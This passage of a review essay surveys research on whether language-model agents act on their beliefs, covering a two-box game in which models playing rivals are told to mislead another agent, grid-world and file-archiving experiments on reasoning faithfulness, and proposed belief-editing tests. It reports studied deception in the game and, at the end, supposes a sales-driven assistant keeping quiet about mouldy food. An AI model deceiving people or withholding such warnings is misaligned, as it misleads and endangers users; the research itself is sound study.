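Predicting what Mary will do is still only answering a question. *Agentic Large Language Models* uses rock-paper-scissors to illustrate the next step, acting on a prediction. In its example, a model may correctly predict that its opponent will play rock again and then play scissors, which loses to rock.

Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026), in *Belief Without Behavior*, studied this step in a virtual room with two similar boxes, one of which contains money. One agent knows which box. The second agent has to find out by watching the first agent's movements, gaze and facial expressions, and by talking to it in three of the ten rounds. At the end, the box nearest the second agent opens. The informed agent is either a partner who should help or a rival who should mislead.

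The researchers also told the informed agent how deeply to reason. At the shallower level, it should act on its own preferences without considering how the other agent will interpret its behaviour. At the deeper level, it should represent the other agent's beliefs and try to influence them. The two levels should differ most between rivals, because a shallow reasoner will walk to the money and reveal its location, while a deeper one will lead its rival to the empty box.

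Each model played 200 trials, 50 in each combination of role and reasoning level. The setup lists 11 vision-language models, which take images as well as text, and two other systems, but the conclusion mentions 16 models. The instructions did not reliably change the vision-language models' behaviour in the expected direction. Some scored respectably only because they kept choosing the same box, which sometimes happened to contain the money.

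Yan and colleagues found failures in both sending and reading signals. Most models' movements and gaze did not point clearly to either box. InternVL3.5-14B moved and looked towards the money when it was supposed to help, but the second agent's final choice was almost unrelated to these signals. As a rival, Qwen3-VL-4B mostly walked towards the money at both reasoning levels, including the one where it should have been misleading.

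The models' prompts included a structured description of the situation, with the agent's preferences, observations and assigned reasoning level, so supplying this structure was not enough to prevent the failures. But the scores measure signals and choices, and don't show whether a model had the right belief about the other agent. Some of the failures may have come from a wrong belief instead of from the step from belief to action.

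One system, PCM-LLM, succeeded in all four conditions. Yan and colleagues had developed it earlier with a separate module for reasoning about other minds, and they present it as a reference point instead of a fair competitor. They say that PCM-LLM successfully deceived the second agent when it played a rival, because the second agent tended to choose the opposite box from the one PCM-LLM's movements and gaze indicated. But PCM-LLM's gaze still pointed mostly towards the money, so the second agent may have been misled by something else, such as speech, or may have distrusted a rival.

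Training two InternVL models on PCM-LLM's actions did not give them its skill. They did worse as helpers, and their signals still did not match the second agent's choices. The study has no human comparison. It also includes no model above 15 billion parameters, so larger models may well do better.

### Agents' beliefs about their surroundings

Two other studies look at an agent's own beliefs about its surroundings, such as whether a door is open. Neither tests theory of mind, but both are useful here because the researchers knew the true state of a small world and could edit the agent's reasoning before it acted.

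In Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, the agent is GPT-oss-20B, which moves around a grid written out as text, picks up a key, unlocks a door and reaches a goal. The researchers used probes to estimate what the model believed about its position, the key and the door. They inferred from its moves how much it valued each position, as in inverse planning. The belief-action gap is then

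gap = expected value of the best action − expected value of the chosen action

where both expectations use the agent's estimated belief. Suppose the agent is 70% sure it is in one cell, where moving right is worth 1 and moving up is worth 0, and 30% sure it is in another, where the values are reversed. Moving right has an expected value of 0.7 and moving up 0.3, so an agent that moves up has a gap of 0.4. An agent that moves right has a gap of zero even if it is wrong about where it is.

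Written reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.47 to 0.27, although the model's position became harder to read from its activations. The agent's actions therefore fitted its estimated beliefs better without those beliefs becoming more precise. The estimate is rough, because after reasoning the inferred values correctly predicted only 45% of new actions, with four possible actions. More direct evidence comes from three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and walked into it anyway.

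Okcu and colleagues then edited the reasoning by adding, at various points, a sentence asserting that the model's second-choice action was correct. They then asked the model to choose immediately. When the model's confidence in its eventual action was below 70%, it switched to the asserted action every time. When its confidence was at least 95%, it still switched in 62.5% of cases. Adding a neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases.

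Edits to activations had much less effect. Steering the activations at the last few tokens of reasoning towards a particular action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction. Replacing all the activations at those tokens with activations from another decision produced the other decision's action in 20.8% of cases.

Neither edit changed a belief, so this comparison doesn't show that written beliefs matter more than internal ones. The added sentence told the model what to do, and the researchers chose the place in the activations because it showed how firmly the model had decided, not what it took to be true. Other edits to the activations might also work better. For faithfulness, the result supports the narrower point that the written reasoning strongly influenced the action, while a property that researchers could read from the activations gave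 them little control over it.

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, came closer to editing a single belief. Their agents, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, have to archive every unlocked log file and leave the locked ones alone. Sometimes an agent receives a message that a file's lock has changed, but not its new state, so the agent has to work it out from earlier events.

Qwen3-8B's actions depended on its written reasoning. The researchers made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file started out locked, and let the model reason about each. In 114 pairs where the lock never changed, the model moved the file 45 times when it was unlocked and never when it was locked. When the researchers swapped the reasoning within each pair, the model moved the locked file in 43 pairs. Changing the history while keeping the reasoning fixed altered the decision in at most two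 pairs.

But the model's move depended much less on the sentences about the lock. When Mouseli and Moayedi edited only those sentences, the model's answer about whether the file was locked shifted, but its move changed in just one pair. The edits left the rest of the reasoning in place, including any plan to move the file. The belief may have led to the plan when the model first wrote it, and the later command may then have followed the plan.

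Beliefs written down on earlier turns could also mislead the model once they were out of date. In 75 cases, a note correctly recorded that a file was unlocked, but a later event locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 of these cases, compared with 10 when the researchers removed the notes. With the notes kept, fresh reasoning reduced the number from 31 to 21. ETI agents had a similar problem with trait profiles when a partner's behaviour changed.

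Giving Qwen3-8B a correct table of every file's lock and location just before the command didn't solve the problem either. The model could then answer questions about the locks almost perfectly, but it still broke the rule in 32 of its 101 attempts to move or delete a file. It broke the rule in 21 of 43 attempts with no help, and in 3 of 52 when it reasoned first. Someone who checked only the table, or only the model's answers about the locks, would have expected far fewer violations.

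A model can therefore use, partly use or ignore a readable belief, and the belief's accuracy doesn't show which. The swapped reasoning was used almost completely, and the table was partly used, since it lowered the proportion of attempts that broke the rule. The edited lock sentences were nearly ignored, although they changed what the model answered when asked.

### Changing one attributed belief

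The same kind of experiment can test social reasoning. Researchers would make a counterfactual edit to one belief that the model attributes to someone, then compare the change in the predicted action with the change that the edit implies:

share of implied change = observed change in P(action) / implied change in P(action)

When Mary wants biscuits rather than milk, editing her belief so that she thinks they are in the fridge instead of the cupboard should lower the probability that she opens the cupboard from 0.9 to 0.1, an implied change of −0.8. If a model's prediction falls from 0.8 to 0.4, it has made half of the implied change, a share of 0.5, so the belief had only part of its effect. A share near 1 would mean that the belief had its full effect, and a share near 0 that it had almost none. In the pedestrian network of Doering and colleagues, which had a built-in channel for beliefs,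 the share was close to zero.

The test also needs cases in which editing the belief should not change the prediction. If Mary wants milk and knows it is in the fridge, she opens the cupboard with probability 0.1 whatever she believes about the biscuits. If the model's prediction changes when that belief is edited, the model is responding to something else about the edit.

*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* comes close to this design. In its main task, Jason can open a box beside him or a basket 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. He can't see the contents but has beliefs about them. He should walk to the basket only if he expects nothing he likes in the box and something he likes in the basket, which is true in 4 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and desires. Most edits to his beliefs should therefore not change his choice, and edits to the containers' actual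 contents should never change it.

GPT-4o's predictions agreed better with this full account than with simpler ones that left out beliefs, desires or costs. But when the researchers recast the same choices as choices between films starting in 5 or 90 minutes, its predictions in the two settings correlated at only 0.48. A belief can have the right effect in one setting and not in another, so researchers would need to repeat each edit in stories that look different but have the same logic. The study also supplied the beliefs in the prompt, whereas the proposed test would edit beliefs that the model itself had attributed.

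SimpleToM's reminder offers an easy way to test whether a model's belief attribution governs its prediction of behaviour. After the model answers that Mary is unaware of the mould, researchers could change that answer to say she is aware, then ask what she will do. If the attribution governs the prediction, the model should switch from predicting that she will pay to predicting that she will report the mould. The benchmark already includes an action for each case.

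If the model has already written "so she will pay", changing the earlier sentence about her awareness may have no effect, as with the locked files, so researchers should delete everything after the edited belief and let the model continue from there. The original story can also contradict the edit, so they should pair each of the two versions of the story with each of the two versions of the record, as Mouseli and Moayedi did with histories and reasoning. If the prediction follows the record in all four combinations, the record governs it, even when the record is wrong.

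To test the model's own actions, researchers must also set the assistant's goal before they can work out what an edit implies. An assistant that knows about the mould and thinks Mary doesn't should warn her. If researchers edit the record so that she already knows, the warning becomes unnecessary, while the assistant's answer about whether the chips are mouldy should stay the same. But an assistant whose goal is to sell as many chips as possible might keep quiet in both cases, and its silence wouldn't show whether it had used the belief.
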